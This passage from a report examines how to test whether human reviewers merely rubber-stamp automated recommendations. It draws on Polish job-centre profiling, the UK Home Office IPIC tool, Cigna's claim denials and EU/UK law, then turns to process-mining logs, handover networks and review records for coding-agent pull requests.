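Suppose a model recommends approval for scores of 600 or more. Applicants with 598 and 602 are almost alike, so reviewers who judge the application itself should approve similar shares of both. If they approve 40% just below the threshold and 90% just above it, the recommendation probably accounts for most of the difference. This jump is evidence of influence only in close cases, where even a careful reviewer might follow the recommendation. The lack of a jump doesn't prove independence either, because reviewers who can see the score may defer to the number itself, and their approvals could then rise gradually.

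When a lender replaces its model, the old and new versions will give different results for some applications. Suppose that, among the applications only the new version favours, reviewers approved 15% before the switch and 85% after it. If approval rates stayed level where both versions agree, a general change in policy or workload is unlikely to explain the rise, and the reviewers seem to have followed the model.

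The software calculates a recommendation for every case but, in a random tenth of cases, hides it until the reviewer has decided. If reviewers agree with the recommendation 99% of the time when they can see it and 80% when they can't, seeing it changed about one decision in five. Those changes could be improvements, since people also make mistakes on their own. To find out, somebody needs to establish the right answers for a sample from both groups. If agreement is 99% in both groups, the reviewers are reaching the same conclusions by themselves.

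To measure *c* directly, testers insert applications with a known right answer and a wrong recommendation, then count how many of those recommendations the reviewers overturn. Ten cases would be enough to tell the two offices apart, because the careful reviewers would catch all ten and the deferential ones would have about a 10% chance of catching even one. Real reviewers will usually fall in between, which takes more cases to measure. If they caught 30 out of 50, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

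| Test | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the threshold | The score, the cut-off and many cases close to it | Nothing else changes at the cut-off, and staff can't push a score across it |
| Change of version | The version used in each case, and stored inputs for running both versions | No other change affected only the applications on which the versions disagree |
| Score withheld | Random selection, and a record of who saw the recommendation | Reviewers don't find the score elsewhere or work harder because it is missing |
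| Seeded errors | Cases with known answers, and someone to stop wrong decisions from taking effect | Reviewers can't recognise the test cases, and the errors are as hard to spot as real ones |

An organisation can run the first two tests on past cases if it kept the right data. The other two need an experiment, but they give the clearest answers because the organisation controls what the reviewer sees.

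The Dutch loan log has too little data for any of the four. It contains no recommendations, model versions or test cases, and it doesn't record whether an employee saw the credit score before deciding. An analyst could search for a score at which refusals suddenly become more common, but would then have to ask the bank whether it used a cut-off there.

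## Polish job centres, British immigration enforcement and a US health insurer

Unlike the Dutch lender, Polish job centres, British immigration enforcement and the US health insurer Cigna are known to have used software that proposes an outcome for a person to confirm. In each case there is some evidence of what those people did. It comes from ministry statistics, surveys, interviews, information requests and journalism rather than process-mining studies, so any claim about what event logs could add is an inference.

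### How Poland arrived at 99.4%

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe the scoring, which was simple addition with no machine learning. The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points. A total above 22 put the person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. People in the third profile had almost no access to training and employment programmes, a restriction that may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

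Counsellors could overrule the result. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) traces the 99.4% acceptance rate to ministry data from the scheme's first half-year. Staff had changed 0.58% of the profiles. About 52% of counsellors had never changed one, and in 32% of the job centres nobody had. Corrections probably became more common later, so the 99.4% rate doesn't describe all five years.

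The tool's developers never properly tested whether the score measured a person's job prospects. They treated the low correction rate as evidence that it did, even though they acknowledged in their own documents that staff avoided making corrections. An acceptance rate can't support their conclusion, because careful and deferential reviewers can both produce a very high one.

A survey from 2019 is more informative. The researchers asked one employee at each of 190 job centres how often they corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them:

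| Corrected a profile that seemed wrong | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| In half of cases | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of these employees usually or always let a result stand that they believed to be wrong. This comes closer to measuring the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn, but it relies on the employees' own judgement of what was wrong and so leaves out errors they didn't notice.

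The survey is hard to reconcile with the early correction rate of 0.58%. If counsellors had corrected half of the profiles they doubted, that rate would mean they doubted only about 1.2% of all profiles. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of staff said in an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their everyday work. Counsellors may have become more willing to intervene by 2019, or they may have overstated how often they intervened.

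### Why counsellors rarely overruled the score

Changing a profile took a counsellor more work than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification, which could also attract the ministry's attention. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, so few counsellors had time to write explanations.

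Sztandar-Sztanderska's later mixed-methods study, *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. The study found four other kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology itself. It also found over-reliance, according to *Human in the Loop* (2025), the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of a seminar on the work. If workload and software design partly cause over-reliance, training counsellors to be more sceptical will not be enough to prevent it.

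Counsellors could also influence a profile without overruling it. They worded the questions themselves and chose which listed answers to tick, and the unemployed person usually couldn't see the list. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when the main problem was the lack of an address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describe such workarounds as one reason staff seldom corrected the result openly.

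The 99.4% figure therefore doesn't prove that counsellors had no influence. Some final approvals may have been a formality because the counsellor had already settled the matter during the interview. In other cases the counsellor may simply have accepted the score. A log that begins with the calculated score can't distinguish these cases.

If the software logged every change to an answer, an analyst could look for counsellors who saw a result, changed an answer and calculated the score again. Without a record of those changes, an unusual number of totals just above or just below 59 would suggest that somebody was steering the scores, provided that counsellors could work out the scoring. Such steering would also make a comparison of cases on either side of the cut-off unreliable.

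The ministry eventually tried to encourage corrections, partly by adding a list of ready-made justifications. An analyst would need to know the date of that change, because a rise in corrections afterwards could mean either that the scores had got worse or that disagreeing had become easier. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government stopped using the tool a year later.

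### A British tool that requires reasons only for disagreement

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next step for immigration enforcement staff to consider in a case. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about it through information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

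An official with a slight doubt can therefore accept the recommendation and move on, or reject it and start writing. With a backlog of cases, some officials will probably accept recommendations they would have rejected if both options took the same effort. The documents show how the system is designed, but not how much the design affects decisions.

The design also distorts the records. If officials accept 920 of 1,000 recommendations and reject 80, the log will contain 80 explanations, all for rejections. An analyst can study why officials reject recommendations but has no explanations for the acceptances, which look the same in the log whether the official studied the file or clicked at once.

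Review times also become misleading. If an explanation takes two minutes to write, rejections will appear to take two minutes longer even when officials think equally hard about every case. An analyst who treats time as a sign of care would wrongly conclude that officials are more careful when they disagree. To avoid this, the system would have to record separately when the official chose to reject and when they submitted the explanation.

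Officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which can raise the apparent acceptance rate. Suppose they later turn 30 of the 80 rejections into acceptances but reverse only 5 acceptances, because they have less time to do so. A table that stores only the latest status would show 945 acceptances and 55 rejections, an acceptance rate of 94.5%, although officials initially accepted 92%. The log needs a separate row for each change, with the name of the person who made it.

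The Home Office denies that its staff merely confirm what the tool recommends. In its reply, quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it said that staff can accept or reject each recommendation, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for either. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. According to the Home Office, IPIC helps to decide which case to work on next, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

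Acceptance targets would put direct pressure on officials to agree, so it matters that there are none. But rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work, and a backlog still adds pressure. Privacy International also disputes the Home Office's account of what the tool does, citing training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in Britain after Brexit.

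An analyst could easily use event logs to test the Home Office's point about the second step, by checking each recommendation accepted in IPIC against the casework system and counting how many led to an action. If staff dropped a third of the accepted recommendations, IPIC's acceptance rate would overstate their deference. If they entered 99% of them in the casework system, the second step would probably be little more than data entry.

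The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, accepted the Home Office's description in November 2024, but in a case about whether the department could withhold documents under freedom of information law. The regulator relied on the department's explanations and on user guides, which show what officials are allowed to do but not how often they do it.

Privacy International then filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool that is used to review the GPS tagging of migrants. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports the group's claim that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group asked the ICO for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the tools, and the ICO was investigating when the article appeared.

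### What 1.2 seconds per claim can prove

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checks whether Cigna covers the claimed test or treatment for the diagnosis given. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica took the figure from internal documents covering more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022. At that rate, doctors spent about 100 hours on them in total. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

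Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up the payment of routine claims and that the review doesn't deny anybody care, because it happens after treatment. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to go ahead.

An average can hide a lot of variation. Fifty denials in ten seconds is 0.2 seconds each. If a doctor spent 0.2 seconds on each of 59 claims and a minute on the sixtieth, the average would also be about 1.2 seconds, and the log might not show which claim received some attention. All fifty claims in a batch can have the same timestamp, so the recorded time between most sign-offs is zero.

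The doctor may also have reviewed the cases before clicking. A doctor could read files all morning and sign the decisions together at noon, or check only a summary of cases a nurse had prepared. A doctor may also have carefully approved the rule for matching procedures with diagnoses and then seen no need to examine individual claims, in which case a human judged the rule and software applied it to each patient.

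A calculation over the whole working day is harder to dispute. A reviewer who signs 3,000 decisions in eight hours has at most 9.6 seconds for each on average, regardless of their order or batch size. The figure would be wrong only if the reviewer also worked on the cases on other days, which an analyst can account for by measuring over a month, or if somebody else did part of the work, which the analyst can check by looking at who opened the files.

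If the limit is ten seconds, the reviewer can't have read a ten-page medical file for every decision. Some decisions may not require it, since ten seconds may be enough to see that a claim is a duplicate, but that isn't enough time to judge whether an unusual treatment was justified. Long review times are weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the file, because it can stay open while the reviewer is away.

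The average profiling interview in Polish job centres took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry figures from the electronic system, and about 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left about 20 seconds per question in the average interview and at most 15 in the shorter ones. One understaffed office estimated seven minutes per interview with 60 to 70 people a day, which would take up a counsellor's entire working day.

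These times suggest that counsellors didn't ask every question, and some said they skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. Counsellors who had met the jobseeker before may sometimes have been right. The timing data can reveal a rushed interview, but only comparing the recorded answers with the jobseeker's real circumstances would show whether the haste caused mistakes.

### Two legal tests for human involvement

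Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes on its own if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm every result. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that rule this out, because the organisation can't fabricate human involvement and oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

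The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every instance.

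Event logs are well suited to part of this test. Decision mining can measure how closely refusals follow a score, and a change in the scoring model can help show whether decisions change too. An analyst wouldn't have to prove that bank employees were careless, because even a careful employee may rely heavily on a score. A close match between scores and refusals isn't conclusive, though, because the bank may have had its own reasons to refuse.

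Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This makes the reviewer's part in the decision more important, so an acceptance rate alone would be weak evidence of meaningful involvement. More useful records would show what the reviewer could see, whether they opened the file, whether they had the authority to refuse, and what happened when the recommendation was wrong.

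The same records could lead to different conclusions under the two tests. Suppose bank employees spend ten minutes on each application, understand how the score works and still follow it 99% of the time. A lawyer could argue that the bank draws strongly on the score, as in the SCHUFA case, and also that the human involvement is meaningful. In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another made the decision, so it is less certain how a court would treat a tool and a reviewer within the same organisation.

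A system can also pass a legal test when an organisation introduces it and fail later, as workloads grow and staff get used to agreeing with it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues that organisations should keep assessing whether human control is effective, because ineffective oversight could even make things worse for the people affected. Logs make these checks easier, although the EU AI Act's logging duties don't necessarily cover every record needed.

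### Removing an approval that changes nothing

A hollow approval may be a waste of time rather than a safeguard in need of repair, as the discussion so far has assumed. Van der Aalst argues that organisations keep adding approvals after incidents and audits but seldom remove them, and he calls the resulting burden "bureaucracy debt". He suggests measuring it with an index that would include the share of controls that influence an outcome. He classes approvals with no measurable influence as pure waste and distinguishes them from necessary safeguards such as legal review and opportunities to appeal.

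The Polish approval step changed only 0.58% of profiles, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how much those changes mattered to the people affected. If each approval took five minutes, approving 1,000 profiles would take about 83 hours and produce roughly six corrections, or one for every 14 hours of work. That could be worthwhile if the corrections gave people back the chance of a training course, but not if they made little difference to anyone.

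Van der Aalst recognises this difficulty and points out that a step that is useless to the administration may still protect the citizen. He also recommends tracing each requirement to its source. An approval that exists only because somebody configured the software that way is a better candidate for removal than one the law requires.

In AI-assisted work, removing the approval can also change the legal position. If the Polish counsellors had stopped confirming the profiles, the job centres could not have said that the software only advised them, and rules on automated decisions might have applied. That could be an improvement, because a person who knows that software made the decision can ask for a human to reconsider it. A counsellor's name on an approval given without real review suggests that a human has already considered the case.

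Before removing an approval, an organisation should test it by planting errors for reviewers to catch. If they catch almost none, the approval isn't protecting anyone in its present form. The organisation can then give reviewers more time and make it as easy to disagree as to agree, or drop the approval and treat the decision as automated.

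## A paint maker's purchase orders and work passed between people and software accounts

When an organisation automates an approval, its event log names a program instead of an employee as the performer. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a log from a multinational maker of paints and coatings, is useful for studying such changes because it labels each user as human or "batch", meaning an automated process. The documentation gives no indication that these processes used AI.

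The log covers 251,734 order items and 1,595,923 events. As at the European financial firm, a case is one line of an order. Of the 627 users, 607 are human and 20 are batch users. Their names are pseudonyms such as user_002 and batch_06, and only the company has the key.

The log is less useful for studying approvals themselves. Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues, in *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, note that it leaves out the procedures for approving orders and settling invoices. The log does record a few related steps, such as "Remove Payment Block". For most items, the system blocks payment if the invoice arrives before the goods, and an employee or a batch program lifts the block later. Lifting the block is a narrow kind of approval, because it depends on whether the goods arrived, not on whether the purchase made sense.

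Porter, Masse and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, found this step, lifting a block, in about 95% of the completed cases that needed it, so the other 5% may be bypasses. It also occurred in 21% of the cases where the goods had arrived in time and it wasn't needed. The cases with the unneeded step took a median of 91 days from order to payment, compared with 72 for the rest. The extra step may not explain the whole delay, since a blocked order may have other problems.

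### Counting handovers

Organisational mining studies the performers in a log and how they work together. Its basic measure is the handover of work, which occurs when one performer completes a step and a different performer does the next step in the same case. Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song, in *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs* (2005), illustrate it with five cases:

| Case | Steps in order |
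|---|---|
| 1 | A (John), B (Mike), C (John), D (Pete) |
| 2 | A (John), C (Mike), B (John), D (Pete) |
| 3 | A (Sue), B (Carol), C (Sue), D (Pete) |
| 4 | A (Sue), C (Carol), B (Sue), D (Pete) |
| 5 | A (Sue), E (Clare), D (Clare) |

The 19 steps form 14 consecutive pairs. In one of them, Clare follows herself, which leaves 13 handovers between different people:

| From / to | John | Mike | Sue | Carol | Pete | Clare |
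|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mike | 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sue | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Pete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Clare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The same numbers can be drawn as a handover network, with an arrow for every count above zero. A double arrow here means two handovers in each direction:

```
Mike <--2--> John --2--> Pete <--2-- Sue <--2--> Carol
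                                      |
                                      1
                                      v
                                    Clare
```

The 2005 paper also counts pairs in which the same person does both steps, while *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* requires two different performers. If D is an approval, Clare did step E and then approved the case herself, and a network without arrows from a person back to themselves does not show this.

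Some arrows don't represent handovers of work. Steps B and C can happen in either order, so when John does C after Mike does B, John isn't waiting for Mike. Van der Aalst and colleagues therefore also define a stricter count, which includes a pair only if the second step depends on the first. This removes the arrows from Mike to John and from Carol to Sue. Pete does depend on Mike's work, but John's step comes between them, so an analyst has to look two steps ahead to find that handover.

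Two related measures ignore the order of the steps. One, "working together," is the share of one person's cases in which another person also took part. John worked on two cases, both with Pete, so the value from John to Pete is 2/2. Pete worked on four cases, so the value from Pete to John is 2/4.

Similarity of tasks compares people by what they do. Mike and Carol never worked on the same case, but their profiles are identical because each did B once and C once. An analyst could use this measure to find a program that has taken over an employee's job, or an account with a human name that does exactly what a known program does.

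Programs often handle far more cases than people do, which can distort such comparisons. If an analyst adds up the differences in how often two people did each step, Sue is 3 away from Carol, and Carol is 4 away from Clare. If Sue had done steps B and C three times each, her distance from Carol would rise to 7, and Carol would seem closer to Clare, though they have no steps in common. A measure that only checks whether each person ever did a step avoids this problem.

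### What the batch users did

Porter and colleagues found that people and software often did the same kinds of work. Both recorded goods receipts, recorded invoices and created order items. How they divided the work varied by supplier:

| Supplier | Step | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | Record goods receipt | Software did 13.7% of 3,802, scattered over the whole period |
| 0264 | Record goods receipt | Shifted to software in February 2018 |
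| 0108 | Record invoice receipt | Mostly software from August 2018 |
| 0299 | Create order item | Both; people deleted about 4% of items soon after software had created them |

The dated shifts probably reflect decisions to automate. The deletions for supplier 0299 may mean that somebody was checking the software's output, though the items could also have been deleted because they were no longer needed.

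The busiest program, batch_06, typically created goods receipts from approved records of services. A receipt created this way adds no independent check that the company got what it ordered. Only 43.7% of completed service cases followed the required sequence with matching amounts, compared with more than 90% of the other cases. Porter and colleagues suspected that the company had automated something it shouldn't have, but couldn't rule out confusion between unit prices and totals.

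They also found 3,384 completed cases in which the same person created the order item and recorded a goods receipt. These made up 1.7% of completed cases but 8.6% of their value. The count covers only human users, so a program that did both steps would not appear in it.

### Finding automated approvals

The simplest search doesn't need a network. An analyst lists every account that performed the approval step, classifies each as a person or a program, and counts their approvals by month. An invented company might get these results:

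| Performer of the approval | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 250 |
| Programs | 50 | 700 |
| No name recorded | 50 | 50 |

Software performed between 70% and 75% of the June approvals, depending on who was behind the unnamed ones. The analyst should work out this range for each step separately. In the paint company's log, 25% of all events have no user, but the share is only 4% for "Clear Invoice", the step that settles a payment. The analyst should also compare similar cases, because the company may simply have had more small orders in June, which software had always approved. (Counting by order item can also mislead when one approval covers many items.)

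The handover network also shows how work has changed for the people who remain. Suppose a manager received 300 cases from two clerks in March and 40 from a scoring program in June. The drop suggests that most of the manager's approvals have gone elsewhere. The change of sender may matter more, because the manager could now be the first person to look at each case. If the company still describes the approval as a second opinion, it should check whether a person or the program gave the first one.

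A person who no longer receives any work may have lost the approval role to software, or may be ill or have changed jobs. Staff records can quickly show which. Van der Aalst and colleagues give the example of two people who often work together but seem unconnected because one was on sabbatical when the log was collected.

A full network is usually too crowded for this kind of search. When van der Aalst and colleagues analysed 4,988 invoices at a Dutch public works office, their network had 406 arrows between just 43 employees. Porter and colleagues limited their networks of the paint company to the most active human users, which made the graphs smaller but removed every handover between people and software. Merging employees with the same role into one node and keeping each program separate would be better for studying automation.

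### Accounts that mislead

All of this relies on the account names, and the paint company may have mislabeled a few accounts. Gutermuth and colleagues noticed that, in one group of orders, user_602 and user_603 always performed the same two steps, creating an item and then changing its approval, often in quick succession. They thought user_602 and several other accounts with unusually uniform activity were very likely not real users. This matters because "Change Approval for Purchase Order" is one of the few approval steps left in the log, and an analyst who relied on the labels would count these steps as human work.

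The evidence is still circumstantial, since people can also do repetitive work quickly. The time of day isn't conclusive either. Porter and colleagues found human accounts that created purchase requests at midnight or 1 a.m., apparently on a schedule. An employee may have prepared those requests during the day and left the system to submit them at night, in which case a person made the decision and a program only carried it out.

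Bursts of activity are ambiguous for the same reason. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC)* describes an earlier log of applications for yearly payments, where the only sign of automation may be one user performing many actions at around the same time. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed fifty denials in ten seconds would produce the same pattern.

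A service account can also hide a person's decision. Suppose a manager approves an order in a phone app, and the app passes the approval to the purchasing system under its own login. The purchasing log then lists a program as the approver, and only the app's records contain the manager's name. An analyst working from the purchasing log wrongly reports the approval as automated.

If three warehouse clerks share one login, handovers between them disappear from the network. A check for segregation of duties will also wrongly flag the login when different clerks did the two steps, and it can't distinguish those cases from ones where a single clerk did both.

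### Timestamps and false handovers

Batch processing also affects the order of events, and every handover depends on that order. After removing cases with impossible dates, Porter and colleagues had 1,587,802 events and 166,419 different timestamps, an average of more than nine events per timestamp. As in the Dutch loan log, events from the same case often share a timestamp, which leaves their order uncertain.

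Suppose a program records a goods receipt and an employee lifts the payment block, both at 14:00:00. The order of the two rows in the file then determines which way the arrow between the program and the employee points in the network. A reader might conclude that the employee responded to the receipt, or that the employee lifted the block before the goods arrived. It is safer to treat such events as simultaneous and count no handover between them.

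Some events seem to have a date but no real time. The earliest and latest events that Gutermuth and colleagues list for the whole log, from 1948 and 2020, both have the time 23:59:00, which looks like a placeholder. Such an event comes after everything else from the same day, even if it happened in the morning.

Porter and colleagues found that the timestamps in two published versions of the log differed by five or six hours. Such a shift could make evening work appear to have happened at midnight, so an analyst has to check the time zone before using working hours to identify software accounts.

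### Joining a robot's log to the process log

Many companies use robotic process automation, in which software robots operate other programs much as an employee would, by clicking buttons and filling in forms. If a robot uses an employee's login, the business system may record only the employee's name, but the robot's own software can keep a detailed record of what it did.

*Bot Log Mining* (Egger, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to combine a software robot's log with the log of the business process it works in. In the paper's example, a robot calculates the pay for a monthly payroll, and the calculation fails in 80% of cases because the robot can't open a spreadsheet. The payroll log contains the failures and their effects on later steps, while the robot's log contains the cause.

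The two logs can be joined only if they share a value, such as a document number. For each event in the process log, the software looks for robot events with the same value. It inserts them after the event that marks the start of the business step, or before the one that marks its completion, and labels each as a robot's work. In the payroll example, opening the spreadsheet, adding up the hours and saving the file would all appear before the completion of "Calculation".

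For approvals, the same join could show that a robot did the work recorded under an employee's name. Each robot event should also include the robot's version, so an analyst could find out which rules were in force. A document number may not be specific enough, because if one document goes through both a check and an approval, an analyst can't tell from the number alone which step the robot performed.

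The shared value is often the hardest part to get. Egger and colleagues examined three leading robot products, and all of them needed custom logging to include it. Without it, an analyst has to infer which events belong together, and mistakes could assign a robot's action to a case that a person handled. The team tested the method on one real robot log and three artificial ones. These tests are enough to show that the join works, but not how often it would expose a disguised robot.

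Egger's *New Data Sources for Process Mining* (2024) describes a later version with twelve measures for the combined log. These include an automation rate and a count of handovers between robots and humans, which a company could track over time.

### Performers as the unit of analysis

A handover network reduces each performer to a single node. It can show that a reviewer receives 500 cases from a program, but not what the reviewer does with them. *Agent Miner* (Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2022) uses agent system mining, which treats a process as the result of interactions between autonomous agents. Its algorithm builds models of the agents and of how they interact. An agent here is any participant in the process, not just an AI system. In tests on public industrial logs, its models often described the process more faithfully than those from conventional process discovery.

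An analyst studying an approval step could compare the models of two reviewers. One might open the file, sometimes ask for documents, and then approve or refuse, while the other only approves. The second reviewer's pattern would justify a closer look, although they may get only easy cases. If two people share a login, the algorithm will combine their behaviour into one model that doesn't describe either person.

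AI agents, which use a model to choose and carry out their own steps, make reliable identities more important. An agent that works with an employee's permissions can leave that employee's name on every approval it gives. In May 2025 Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in the directory companies use to manage employees' accounts. If the purchasing system records that identity, analysts can find the agent's approvals with an ordinary check of who performed each step.

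To reconstruct a decision, the log would need a number for each run and the version of the model as well as the agent's separate identity, including when one agent passes work to another. A company can run many copies of an agent under one identity, and it can change the underlying model without changing the name. The log should also store the employee for whom the agent acted in a separate field from the performer, because that employee may never have seen the case.

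## Software projects with coding agents, and records that belong to several cases

Even when a log identifies every performer correctly, it can give the wrong number of approvals. Suppose a manager spends two minutes looking over a list of 40 invoices and approves them all with one click. An ordinary event log allows only one case identifier per row. If each invoice is a case, the analyst has to copy the approval into 40 traces, and the manager appears to have given 40 approvals. If each copy also includes the two minutes, the log shows 80 minutes of review.

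### How flattening changes the number of approvals

Process miners call this conversion flattening, and *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020) defines it formally. The analyst picks one type of object, such as an invoice, to serve as the case. Every event then gets one row for each object of that type it involves. If *n(e)* is the number of invoices in event *e*, then

rows in the flattened log = sum of *n(e)* over all events

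If a manager approves 40 invoices with one click, the flattened log records that approval as 40 rows. If the manager then approves another 60 invoices one at a time, the log contains 100 approval rows for 61 actual approvals.

A log with one case per invoice leaves out any event that involves no invoice, because its *n(e)* is 0. Suppose the manager also refused ten orders before any supplier had billed for them. The log would omit all ten refusals, and an acceptance rate calculated from it would be 100%.

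*An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) uses the term "convergence" for the copying of one event into several cases. It uses "divergence" for a different error, in which one case contains repeated steps that have nothing to do with each other. Take an order for a laptop and some chairs, with these three steps:

| Time | Step | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Approve | Laptop |
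| 09:10 | Pay | Laptop |
| 09:20 | Pay | Chairs |

If the order is the case, the trace is Approve, Pay, Pay, which looks as if the company paid twice for the same thing. The trace also satisfies the rule that every Pay must follow an Approve in the same case, even though nobody approved the chairs.

Treating each item as a separate case reveals the missing approval, but it also copies any approval of the whole order into every item's trace. This duplication caused the false alarms at the European financial firm.

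### Events that link to several objects

An object-centric event log stores each event once and links it to everything it involves. Part of the log for the 40 invoices could look like this:

| Event | Activity | Time | Linked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Receive | 2 March, 09:02 | Invoice 1 |
| e2 | Receive | 2 March, 09:05 | Invoice 2 |
| e41 | Approve | 4 March, 14:10 | Invoices 1 to 40 (approved), A. Moss (approver) |
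| e42 | Pay | 5 March, 06:00 | Invoice 1 (paid), Payment 88 (created) |

There is now one approval, and an analyst can still find it from any of the 40 invoices.

The main format for such logs is OCEL 2.0, which Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023) set out in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*. Events have a type and a timestamp. Objects have a type, such as invoice or supplier, and data that can change over time, so the log can keep both the amount a manager approved and the amount somebody entered later. Each event-to-object link can carry a qualifier, like the words in brackets in the table. Object-to-object links record relationships that don't depend on an event, for example that invoice 1 belongs to order 7.

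Both kinds of link matter for approvals. According to *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024), analysts mostly use event-to-object links for process discovery and conformance checking, and object-to-object links for filtering and querying. If a manager approved order 7 and the company later paid invoice 1, only the link between the order and the invoice shows that the approval may have covered the payment.

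OCEL events have no duration, so measuring how long a review took requires one event for opening the file and another for the decision.

### A software project as an event log

Software projects are a good place to try process mining, because their records are public and already contain many links. On GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, an issue describes a fault or a request. A commit saves a set of changes. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the project, and a reviewer can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. Merging an approved pull request puts its changes into the project.

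Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, give a short example. Alice opens issue 42, Bob commits a change and opens pull request 17, Alice reviews and merges it, and a bot closes the issue. All six events link to the issue, four of them also link to the pull request, and three link to the commit. (The row for Alice's review doesn't include her verdict, which an analyst of approvals would need.)

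The team then mined eight years of records from the open-source project Commitizen. The log had 21,488 events, 1,459 issues, 2,765 commits and 589 accounts. The team wanted to design AI agents that match the project's existing roles, so the software used fixed rules to give each account one of eight roles. For example, an account that took part in issues but never committed anything became an "issue reporter", while a "maintainer" needed at least 20 commits across three kinds of work. The 425 issue reporters took part in 16,037 events, the eight maintainers in 2,149 and the six bots in 3,394.

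The eight role logs contain 22,196 events in total, 708 more than the full log. An event involving accounts with different roles goes into each role's log, so splitting the data by role brought back some of the double counting.

The study can't show who approved what. None of the eight roles is a reviewer, although the issue reporters' activities include reviews. The extraction tool didn't parse pull requests, and Bala and colleagues had to infer tasks from commit messages, which worked for only 62.2% of commits. They also had to flatten the log again for two of the three mining techniques, because those algorithms accept only one case per event.

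Ten students and researchers then read the specifications of four of the agents and rated how clearly these defined when an agent may act alone and when it must wait for a person. The median score was 2 out of 5. Records of past work don't necessarily contain that rule, so a company would have to supply it separately.

### Who reviews the agents' pull requests

Researchers have studied reviews of AI-written code mostly with AIDev, a public dataset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. A smaller set of 33,596 includes review records. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from 2,807 fairly popular projects.

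Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined this smaller set. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the projects that had both:

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Only automated reviewers | 23% | 41% | 35% |
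| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

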